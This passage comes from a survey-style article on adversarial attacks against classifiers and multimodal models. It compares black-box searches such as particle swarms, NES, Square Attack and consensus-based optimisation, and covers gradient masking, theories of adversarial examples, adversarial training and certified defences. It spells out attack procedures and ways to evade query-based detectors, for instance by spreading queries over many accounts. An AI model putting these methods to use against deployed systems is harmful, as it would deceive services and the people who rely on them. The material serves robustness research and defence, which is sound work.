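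Another approach keeps the generator and improves the search. *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (2022) attacks private models fine-tuned from a public one. The public model serves as the surrogate, and its gradients guide an evolutionary search of the generator's latent space. The two models may have different sets of classes, so the attack uses soft labels to relate the two sets.

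*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) describes MCG, an attack whose generator isn't fixed. The generator is first trained on many attacks against known models. During an attack on a new model, MCG uses the query results to update the generator, which shifts the range of perturbations it is likely to produce. A conventional query-based search can then start from this updated range. If the target doesn't share the surrogate's weaknesses, the attacker can adapt by changing the generator, which a swarm confined to 50 latent numbers can't do. But a network has far more than 50 parameters, so a few hundred queries can probably correct it only slightly.

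## How these attacks compare with gradient-based attacks and other searches

An attacker who has the target model's gradients has little reason to use a particle swarm. Without gradients, a swarm often works, but other searches seem to need fewer queries on images. The kind of change a search makes to the input seems to matter more than how it picks the next change. Defenders can also test their models with gradient-free attacks, because some of these find errors that a defence hides from gradient-based attacks but does not remove.

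### The cases side by side

The figures below come from one typical experiment for each attack, with PGD added for comparison. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Attack and task | Access | Queries per input | Time per input | Size of change | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdversarialPSO, CIFAR-10 | Scores | 1,224 | 8 s | L2 of 1.41 | 99.6% |
| SirenAttack, command words | Scores | Up to 225,000 | 101 s | SNR of 22 dB | 95% |
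| Swarm with sememes, film reviews | Scores | – | – | 8% of words | 91% |
| LoSA, image pairs | Scores | Up to 8,000 | – | Visible logo | 29–90% |
| AdvGAN, CIFAR-10 | Gradients in training | 0 | Under 0.01 ms | L∞ of 8/255 | 95–99% |
| FAPG, command words | Gradients in training | 0 | 0.05 s | L∞ of 0.03 | 98% |
| AudioShield, commercial recognisers | Surrogate's gradients in training | 0 | 0.4 s | L∞ of 0.5 in latent code | 78–91% |
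| Genetic search of a GAN, digits | Scores | 5,000 or more | – | No original image | 35% |
| Swarm with trained generator | Surrogate and scores | Up to 500 | – | – | – |
| PGD, command words | Gradients | 0 | 1.36 s | L∞ of 0.03 | 96% |

Few of these rows can be ranked against each other, because L2 distance, signal-to-noise ratio and the share of replaced words have no common scale. The attacks also have different goals. AdversarialPSO's 99.6% is for untargeted attacks, and its targeted attacks on the same classifier succeeded only 72% of the time. The 91% for film reviews falls to roughly 66% if an attack counts only when people still give the sentence its original label. The 35% for digits is a share of generated images, not an attack success rate. Li and colleagues published only relative gains for the swarm with a trained generator. The zeros in the query column exclude training.

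FAPG and PGD can be compared because they attacked the same command classifier under the same limit. SirenAttack's limit of 800 on a 16-bit recording is about 0.024 on the same scale, so it could change the recording slightly less than PGD could. It reached a similar success rate but took roughly 75 times as long as PGD. The networks and hardware differed, so this factor is only a rough guide to how much slower a swarm search is than following the gradient.

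### What a gradient is worth

A small change $\delta$ to the input raises the loss by about $\|g\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $g$. A white-box attacker can compute $g$ with one backward pass and move along it, which makes $\cos\theta = 1$. A random direction is usually almost at right angles to $g$, so a step of the same size changes the loss much less.

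We can see why by rotating the axes so that the gradient points along the first one. The squared cosine is then the square of the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same expected value, so each has an expected value of $1/d$.

| | CIFAR-10 pixels | Short latent vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates, $d$ | 3,072 | 50 |
| Expected squared cosine, $1/d$ | 0.00033 | 0.02 |
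| Typical cosine, $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| Queries for a full gradient by finite differences | 6,144 | 100 |

A random step in pixel space therefore typically changes the loss by only 1.8% as much as a gradient step of the same L2 length, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. In a latent space with 50 coordinates, a random step typically changes the loss by 14% as much as the best step of the same length in that space. Even that best step may achieve little unless the generator has learned the target's weaknesses, as TREMBA's had.

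A particle swarm does better than random steps because its particles move towards the best positions found so far. But each query returns only one fitness value for the whole image, so it doesn't show which of the 3,072 changes helped.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

NES, the search that TREMBA runs in its latent space, also works directly on pixels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, draw random vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and query the model on both sides of the current image $x$:

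$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(t \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(t \mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Here $P(t \mid \cdot)$ is the model's confidence in the target class and $\sigma$ is a small distance. The method uses finite differences along random directions instead of along single pixels. The attack then takes a PGD step using the sign of $\hat g$.

The estimate is crude but useful. If the score is nearly linear around $x$, the squared cosine between $\hat g$ and the true gradient is roughly $n/(n+d)$, where $n$ is the number of query pairs and $d$ is the number of coordinates. With 25 pairs, or 50 queries, the cosine is about 0.09 on CIFAR-10 pixels. This is five times the cosine for a single random direction, and moving along the estimate usually increases the score. If the search uses only 50 coordinates, the same number of pairs gives a cosine of about 0.58.

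In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, with an L∞ limit of 0.05, the method succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. ZOO may need hundreds of thousands. Ilyas and colleagues also built a version that sees only the predicted label. It starts from an image of the target class, adds random noise to the current image many times, and uses the share of noisy copies that keep the target label in place of the score. This version succeeded on 90% of 100 images, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries. The image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a median attack at that price would have cost about $22 with scores and $6,500 with labels alone.

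### Searching with random squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs the model's output scores but estimates no gradient, and it keeps only one candidate at a time.

1. The program covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it shifts every colour value up or down by the full limit $\epsilon$, choosing the direction at random for each colour.
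2. It picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, again choosing at random for each colour.
3. It queries the model and keeps the square only if the right class's lead over the best wrong class has shrunk.
4. It returns to step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

On a 224 × 224 image, the squares start at about 50 pixels wide and shrink to about 3 by the end of a full 10,000-query run. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks slide small square filters across an image, and for a given number of pixels, a square or near-square patch fully covers the most filter positions. When they scattered the changed pixels over the image and chose the direction of each change independently, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401.

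The table compares the average number of queries in successful untargeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, with an L∞ limit of 0.05. The figures for Square Attack and SignHunter, which searches for the signs of the gradient's coordinates, are from Andriushchenko and colleagues. The others are from *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026).

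| Search | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES, low-resolution changes | 1,388 | 1,044 | 729 |
| Consensus-based, low-resolution changes | 417 | 250 | 140 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Consensus-based, random squares | 227 | 96 | 40 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 |

Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on none for the other two models. It needed a median of one query on VGG16, so the random stripes alone fooled the model for at least half the images.

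### Is PSO a good choice?

Neither of those studies tested a particle swarm, so the comparison is indirect. AdversarialPSO succeeded on 82% of images on Inception-v3 and averaged 2,833 queries, 14 times as many as Square Attack. But Square Attack changes almost every pixel value by the maximum allowed. On an image of this size, that produces an L2 distance of up to 26, nearly seven times the average of 3.83 that Mosli and colleagues report for AdversarialPSO.

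Square Attack's L2 version is a fairer comparison with the swarm. With a limit of 5, it succeeded on 93% of Inception-v3 images and averaged 1,100 queries over its successes. It still did better than the swarm, but by a smaller margin. It used a little over a third as many queries as the swarm, while the L∞ version used a fourteenth. The two-group swarm of Suryanto and colleagues had the same L∞ limit of 0.05 as the attacks in the table. It averaged 2,472 queries on ImageNet and failed on 11 of 100 images, possibly against a different classifier.

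In text attacks, PSO had a slightly higher success rate than beam search but used about six times as many queries.

### Consensus-based optimisation

Consensus-based optimisation (CBO) is a relative of PSO with a mathematical theory behind it. In each round, the program computes a weighted average of the particles' positions, the consensus point:

$$c = \frac{\sum_n x_n\, e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}$$

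where $f$ is the quantity to minimise and a larger $\alpha$ gives the best particles more weight. Suppose three particles have 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 in one coordinate and losses of 2, 1 and 3. With $\alpha = 1$ the consensus point is at 0.485, and with $\alpha = 5$ it is at 0.499, almost on the best particle. Every particle then moves towards $c$ and receives random noise in proportion to its distance from $c$, so distant particles explore widely and close ones settle.

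Unlike PSO, CBO has no velocities and no memory of past best positions. Mathematicians have proved, under certain conditions on $f$, that a CBO swarm with infinitely many particles gathers at the best point even if there are other local optima. These proofs give little assurance that the 50 particles Roith and colleagues used would do the same.

In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.05, CBO succeeded on every image and averaged 494 queries, compared with 1,822 for NES. This limit keeps the L2 distance below 2.8. AdversarialPSO's targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 distance of 2.9, took 6,512 queries and failed 28% of the time. The classifiers differed, but a gap this large is fairly strong evidence that AdversarialPSO uses its queries inefficiently.

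CBO lost its advantage on harder tasks. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, it averaged 14,478 queries, compared with 10,164 for NES and 6,662 for CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that Occam also uses. It needed slightly more queries than NES on ResNet-50 and somewhat fewer on VGG16.

Roith and colleagues also tried a variant, consensus hopping, which places all the particles around their weighted average (the consensus point) in every round. They proved that, with enough samples and small steps, both this variant and NES approximately follow the gradient. The two performed almost identically, so a swarm that keeps regrouping in this way behaves much like a gradient estimator.

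A swarm that stays spread out may do better where the gradient gives little guidance. When the attacker could change only one pixel, CBO succeeded on 11.0% of images against VGG16, differential evolution on 11.1% and NES on 3.1%. Switching to a different pixel changes the score abruptly, so the gradient at the old position is little help in predicting the score at the new one. No matching test has been run with PSO, but it might justify the queries it uses on this kind of problem.

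### Seven general-purpose optimisers

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, propose such attacks as a benchmark for optimisers. They first ran a simple local search many times on each image. The search raises random pixel values until the classifier makes an error, then shrinks each change as far as it can. The runs ended in different solutions of varying quality, so they conclude that the problem has many local optima.

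This experiment doesn't establish the conclusion, though it may be right. Suppose a classifier gives the wrong answer once the changes to two pixels add up to 0.10. The local search could stop at changes of 0.10 and 0, or at 0.04 and 0.06, because shrinking either change alone would restore the right answer. Yet only one solution, 0.05 and 0.05, has the smallest L2 distance, and a smooth path leads to it. The final losses in Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs clustered tightly, which also suggests that an attacker with gradients seldom gets stuck at a much worse optimum.

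The main experiment compares an evolutionary algorithm, four versions of differential evolution, the grey wolf optimiser and a method called INFO. It doesn't include PSO. The grey wolf optimiser, in which candidates move towards the three best ones, is probably the most similar to PSO. Each method used 500 candidates for up to 500 rounds, for a maximum of 250,000 evaluations, and could change every pixel value independently.

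At a pixel limit of 0.01, the attacks succeeded on only a few per cent of CIFAR-10 images and on no ImageNet images. Zarzecki and Arabas state that most methods fooled the classifier on most images at 0.1 and 0.2. Their CIFAR-10 results support this only at 0.2, where 34 of 35 combinations of method and distance penalty succeeded on more than half of the images, compared with 10 of 35 at 0.1.

The evolutionary algorithm had the highest success rate on CIFAR-10, 97.4% at a limit of 0.2 and 81.8% at 0.1, each with its best penalty setting. On ImageNet, it tied with the grey wolf optimiser at 90% for a limit of 0.1, and five methods reached 100% at 0.2. Zarzecki and Arabas rank the evolutionary algorithm and SHADE, a self-adjusting form of differential evolution, highest overall because they combined high success with small changes to the images. The ImageNet percentages are all multiples of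 5, which suggests that only 20 images were tested, so small differences there mean little.

With no distance penalty, the average time to the first success was 1.0 in almost every case, probably measured in rounds of 500 candidates. Whatever the unit, random starting noise had already fooled the classifier in these attacks, and the search turned almost no failures into successes. Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image at half the pixel limit, with 73 queries on average. The ImageNet classifier here was the smaller ResNet-18, so Square Attack's advantage probably comes mostly from trying squares instead of changing 150,528 values independently.

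CBO's results support the same conclusion. When Roith and colleagues replaced its usual noise with random squares, the average number of queries it used on ResNet-50 fell from 250 to 96, close to Square Attack's 73.

### Specialised attacks and a radar test

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in a common framework. Among score-based attacks, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. MCG, which adapts a trained generator using its query results, was the best overall. The best label-only attack, CISA, also uses a surrogate model. A good surrogate therefore seems to help more than a better search, though Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that query counts leave out the work of training one.

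Zheng and colleagues also found that two newer networks, ViT (a transformer) and ConvNeXt (a convolutional network), withstood query attacks better than the older ResNet-50 and VGG19. Most of the low query counts above come from older networks, so they may not hold for newer ones.

The most direct test of PSO changes a few physical variables rather than pixels. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who places four metal reflectors on or near a military vehicle so that a radar recognition system misidentifies it from any side. Thirteen numbers describe the reflectors' positions and angles. The paper compares four optimisers, each given the same number of evaluations.

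| Optimiser | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Genetic algorithm | 63.6% |
| Differential evolution | 48.6% |
| Particle swarm | 48.1% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 35.0% |

PSO should do well on a problem with thirteen variables, so its result is disappointing. Its settings may explain some of the gap. Lemeire and colleagues set the pull towards each particle's own best position to 0.6 and the pull towards the swarm's best to 1.0, both well below the usual value of about 1.5. They tuned only the genetic algorithm further, which raised its success rate to 69.1%. Randomly placed reflectors that still faced all sides succeeded only 7.4% of the time, so the search was essential here, unlike with the infrared patches.

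The choice of optimiser may matter more as the task gets harder. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared three evolution strategies on image classifiers. All three fooled the networks easily in most cases, and they differed clearly in success and query counts only in the harder set-ups.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking happens when a defence makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classification. Raising a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. Raising it to 0.46 changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, which may still cause an error.

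Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways defences mask gradients. Some defences include steps with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed on one run may be wrong for the next. Others run the input through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

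"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, mostly by recovering a usable gradient. If a defence includes a rounding step, for example, the attacker can run the real defence forwards, then compute the gradient as if the rounding changed nothing. The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training.

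Square Attack exposes some gradient masking without any such repair. Andriushchenko and colleagues set an L2 limit of 2.5 when they attacked the MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ perturbations. Lower network accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Accuracy that remained |
| --- | --- |
| PGD, 1 start | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
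| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

Someone who tested these networks only with PGD would have greatly overestimated their robustness to L2 perturbations. Mądry and colleagues had expected attackers with less information than PGD to do worse. Square Attack also slightly beat their PGD result under the L∞ limit the networks were trained for, leaving 88.25% accuracy compared with 89.62% for PGD from 50 starts. It could use up to a million queries per digit.

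The other three black-box attacks show that avoiding the model's gradients is not enough. SignHunter tries only a limited set of extreme points, which suits an L∞ limit much better than an L2 one. Attacks that estimate the slope from very small changes, as ZOO does, can have the same problem as gradient-based attacks. In the rounding example, a change of 0.0001 would almost always give an estimated slope of zero.

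A particle swarm compares images that lie further apart, so it should still work against this kind of masking if its steps are large enough. Defensive distillation barely affected the genetic attack of Liu and colleagues, which also compares whole images. But a weak defence can also look strong if the swarm runs out of queries.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- single-step attacks beat repeated ones;
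- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- attacks with no distance limit fail on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a looser limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence works, because the signs don't cover every case of masking. Researchers had by then begun to treat their absence as proof. A defence that adds random noise inside the network can pass all five checks and still fail against an attack designed for it.

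## What the attacks show about the robustness of learned models

Small changes to the input can make almost any undefended model fail, and attackers can find these changes with or without the model's gradients. Researchers disagree about why the changes work. Experiments on transfer mostly favour the view that different models rely on the same fragile patterns, but this doesn't explain every adversarial example. Defences have improved slowly. The best classifier on the main public benchmark still gets about a quarter of small photographs wrong under attack, and the kind of training it uses protects models much less against changes that were not part of the training.

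### What success and failure prove

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any perturbation within a stated limit. Nobody can test every perturbation, so researchers attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model makes an error within the limit, but a failed attack doesn't rule out such errors, because a better attack might find one.

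A weak attack is worth running if it succeeds on inputs where stronger attacks fail. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly and an attack breaks 850 of those. The model still classifies 50 correctly, so its robust accuracy on these inputs is at most 5%. If a second attack breaks only 300 of the 900, but 20 of them are among the 50 that the first attack missed, the upper bound falls to 3%.

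RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, relies on this principle. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. One of them, Square Attack, searches without using gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), retests of more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack often gave a robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the published figure.

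The bound is valid only if every example counted as a success stays within the limit and its original label is still correct. AdversarialPSO can loosen its starting limit, so its main results give no bound for that limit. The sentiment attack's successes include sentences for which people no longer accepted the original label, so counting every success would make the model look less robust than it is.

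### Nearly linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ values, the weights have an average size of $m$, and the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by

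$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.01$, this is about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image and 47 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and would typically change the sum by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.017 for the small image and 0.12 for the large one.

The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Any perturbation that points roughly along the gradient will raise the loss, and models trained on similar data may learn similar weights. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits against a deep network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to patterns it has learned. When both the deep network and the linear classifier were wrong, they gave the same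 wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the deep network and the RBF network was only 54.3%.

If a network's loss were linear, however, one large step would work as well as many small ones. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that attacks that take many steps do much better than FGSM, which takes only one. On spoken commands, PGD, a multi-step attack, succeeded about eight times as often as FGSM under the same limit. Linearity probably explains why tiny changes add up, but it doesn't fully describe the errors that attackers find.

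### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many adversarial examples come from patterns that really do predict the right answer. For a problem with two classes, let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let a feature $f$ be any number computed from the input. A useful but non-robust feature satisfies

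$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the allowed perturbations. Suppose a faint texture has an average strength of +0.1 in photographs of cats and −0.1 in photographs of dogs. A classifier gains accuracy by using it. If an attacker can shift its strength by 0.3 without anyone noticing, the texture in a cat photograph falls to −0.2 and becomes evidence for a dog.

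The main experiment tests whether such patterns are useful by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. The relabelled images look mislabelled to a person, with dogs called cats and ships called horses. Yet a new classifier trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

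In one version, every class had a fixed replacement label, so all the dog images might be labelled "cat". A model that learned only the features people see would call real dogs cats. The new classifier must instead have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs of cats. This is strong evidence that at least some perturbations contain predictive patterns. It also gives a natural explanation of transfer, since separately trained models are likely to learn the same patterns.

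*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some of these patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as natural image features, which should also let a model learn good general representations.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes. They also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust model uses, and found that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got a robust accuracy of 2.0% at a limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the rebuilt images still contained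 non-robust features.

Crawford and colleagues divide adversarial examples into those that use predictive features and those that exploit quirks of one trained network, which they call bugs. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changes the copies' outputs substantially, it probably uses features that all the networks learned.

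After slight cropping, rotation and recolouring, ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the correct label. The bugs needed smaller perturbations, while stronger attacks mostly used predictive features. Adversarial training protected well against the bugs, but sufficiently large perturbations could still manipulate the predictive features.

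### Geometry and overlapping features

Another explanation is that the region of inputs a network assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the real images of that class. Salvatore and colleagues studied the region that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. On CIFAR-10, real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 effective dimensions. An ordinary classifier's region for that class has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, and most of the images in it look like noise. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, a photograph of a dog is likely to be close to it.

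A simplified model treats the class region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a $D$-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the region includes the term $(D-d)/6$, which is about 509 when $d$ is 20 and 2 when $d$ is 3,060. A further term accounts for the region's limited size and brings the total to about 50 when $d$ is close to $D$.

This model doesn't explain why such small perturbations work. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation allowed on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit of 8/255. The measurements on real networks are better evidence. Across 18 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer effective dimensions and a greater distance to the region, but even the most robust had about 250 effective dimensions.

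The way Salvatore and colleagues measure dimensionality may exaggerate its link to fragility, though. They start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. If a fragile network needs only a small change to become confident, the samples will remain almost as varied as the noise they started from. High dimensionality could then be partly a result of fragility rather than its cause.

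Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 dimensions. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many. If 200 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, activating each by 0.05 adds 1.0 to the target's activation.

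Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18 they could only measure overlap indirectly and could not change it, so they don't know how much it contributes to real attacks. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links the reduction in overlap to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the remaining ones have more room.

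### What transfer and low-dimensional search add

The searches described earlier show that adversarial examples occupy large regions, rather than being rare points scattered among correctly classified inputs. If they were rare points, a program that tries a few dozen or a few hundred images would almost never find one. Yet Square Attack's random starting stripes alone fooled VGG16 on at least half of the images. Both the linear and the geometric explanation are consistent with such large regions.

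Universal perturbations support the same conclusion for sound, because one perturbation works on many recordings. Abdoli and colleagues could make one even with only a single recording from the target dataset. Their perturbations also transferred to some extent between models, especially in untargeted attacks.

Transfer gives more support to the shared-features explanation. In Dual-Flow's targeted tests, the attack that treated each image separately did best on its surrogate model but worst on other models, where trained generators did much better. One would expect this difference if both bugs and shared features exist.

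TREMBA and AutoZOOM both search a small space, but this helped much more in TREMBA, where the space came from a generator trained to fool surrogate networks. Geometry alone doesn't explain why directions learned from one network work so well on another.

Which features models share may depend partly on their design. NAT's generators, trained against a convolutional network, fooled other convolutional networks much more often than transformers. If the attacks had relied on patterns that predict the right answer equally well for every kind of model, they should have transferred better to transformers. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on one explanation and that several of the proposed causes could act together.

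### Adversarial training in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model in each category. All four models combine an adversarially trained network with MeanSparse, a method that removes small variations in the network's internal values.

| Dataset and limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model |
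| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Robustness has improved since 2017, when the best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy under attack. But the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so improvement may have slowed, or researchers may have moved to other problems.

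These robust accuracies are still upper bounds. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that the leading CIFAR-10 model kept 78.2% accuracy against 50 steps of PGD, about three points more than against AutoAttack. The method removes small internal variations, which could also mask gradients, so an attack designed for it might lower the figures further.

The gap in accuracy between robust models and the best ordinary models comes partly from differences in architecture and training data. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one with the same or a similar architecture, the average loss of accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit and 8.5 on ImageNet. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably decide that this loss is too large.

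Larger models and more data improve robustness, but probably not enough. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many CIFAR-10 classifiers, varying model size and the amount of generated data. They fitted a formula to the results and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors they considered. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes that training methods don't improve.

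The benchmark itself may partly explain the predicted plateau. In a small study, people gave the original label to only about 90% of the images produced by AutoAttack against the best of these classifiers. The attack had changed some images so much that, for example, a "horse" no longer looked like one. To get a perfect score, a classifier would have to give labels that people reject. This problem probably matters most for robust models, because an attacker has to change visible features to fool them.

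*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average attack success rate fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size. This average covers random perturbations, masks, added objects and ordinary image corruptions, so it provides little evidence about attacks that search for a model's worst errors.

### Protection against other kinds of change

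Training a model to resist small perturbations only partly protects it against other attacks. The MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ perturbations were easy to fool with generated digits, and with Square Attack under an L2 limit. But LGC, the label-only latent search by Khine and colleagues, needed much larger changes to fool an adversarially trained transformer than an ordinary one, even though the training had not used LGC.

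Adversarial training of Whisper-small greatly weakened the best waveform attack but barely affected an attack on speech features. Patches are a different problem because they can change part of an image completely. A defender who expects patches needs to test the model against them directly, as Hu and colleagues did with an infrared detector.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance can change the model's answer on a given input. In randomised smoothing, the program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, no perturbation shorter than

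$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in L2 distance can change the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. The program estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. If certification covers 30 of the 1,000 inputs in the earlier example and attacks leave 50 standing, the true figure is between 3% and 5%. But the guaranteed distances are often small. Covering every L∞ perturbation of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image would require an L2 distance of 6.1, more than ten times the 0.58 in this example. The proof also says nothing about generated images or patches that lie outside the guaranteed distance.

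### Detecting a search from its queries

A service can also try to stop the search instead of making the model more robust. AdversarialPSO sends over a thousand altered copies of the same photograph, which few ordinary users would do. A detector can store a short fingerprint of each query, compare it with earlier fingerprints, and block an account after too many close matches.

These detectors work well against attackers who ignore them, but adaptive attackers have evaded several published designs. An attacker can learn roughly how similar two queries can be before the detector flags them, then take larger steps or crop and rotate the images to keep the queries less similar than that. An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. If the service allows 20 close matches per account, AdversarialPSO would need 62 accounts for its average of 1,224 queries on CIFAR-10.

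The service could compare queries across all accounts, but many people may innocently send the same news photograph, and consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical. Stricter rules would also flag more of these innocent users. Detection can still make an attack slower and more expensive, but it does nothing against an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a surrogate and sends it once.

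### Large vision-language and audio-language models

Training on far more data has not removed the problem. Salvatore and colleagues found that the region of images CLIP scored highly for "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, as did the region for a string of meaningless letters. LoSA's logos fooled CLIP and some captioning models, and a targeted generator often made Qwen-VL and LLaVA confirm that absent objects were present.

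Recognisers built on large language models don't seem much safer. AudioShield disrupted almost as many clips on Qwen-Audio and MooER as on most of the other recognisers, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that giving a model more computing time per answer can greatly improve its robustness if training has prepared it to follow security instructions on attacked inputs. Better performance on ordinary data didn't necessarily bring better performance under attack. Most of the models tested were fairly small vision-language models. None of these experiments covered the strongest models of late 2026, so how well those models resist a determined search is still unknown.

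### Do small perturbations matter in practice?

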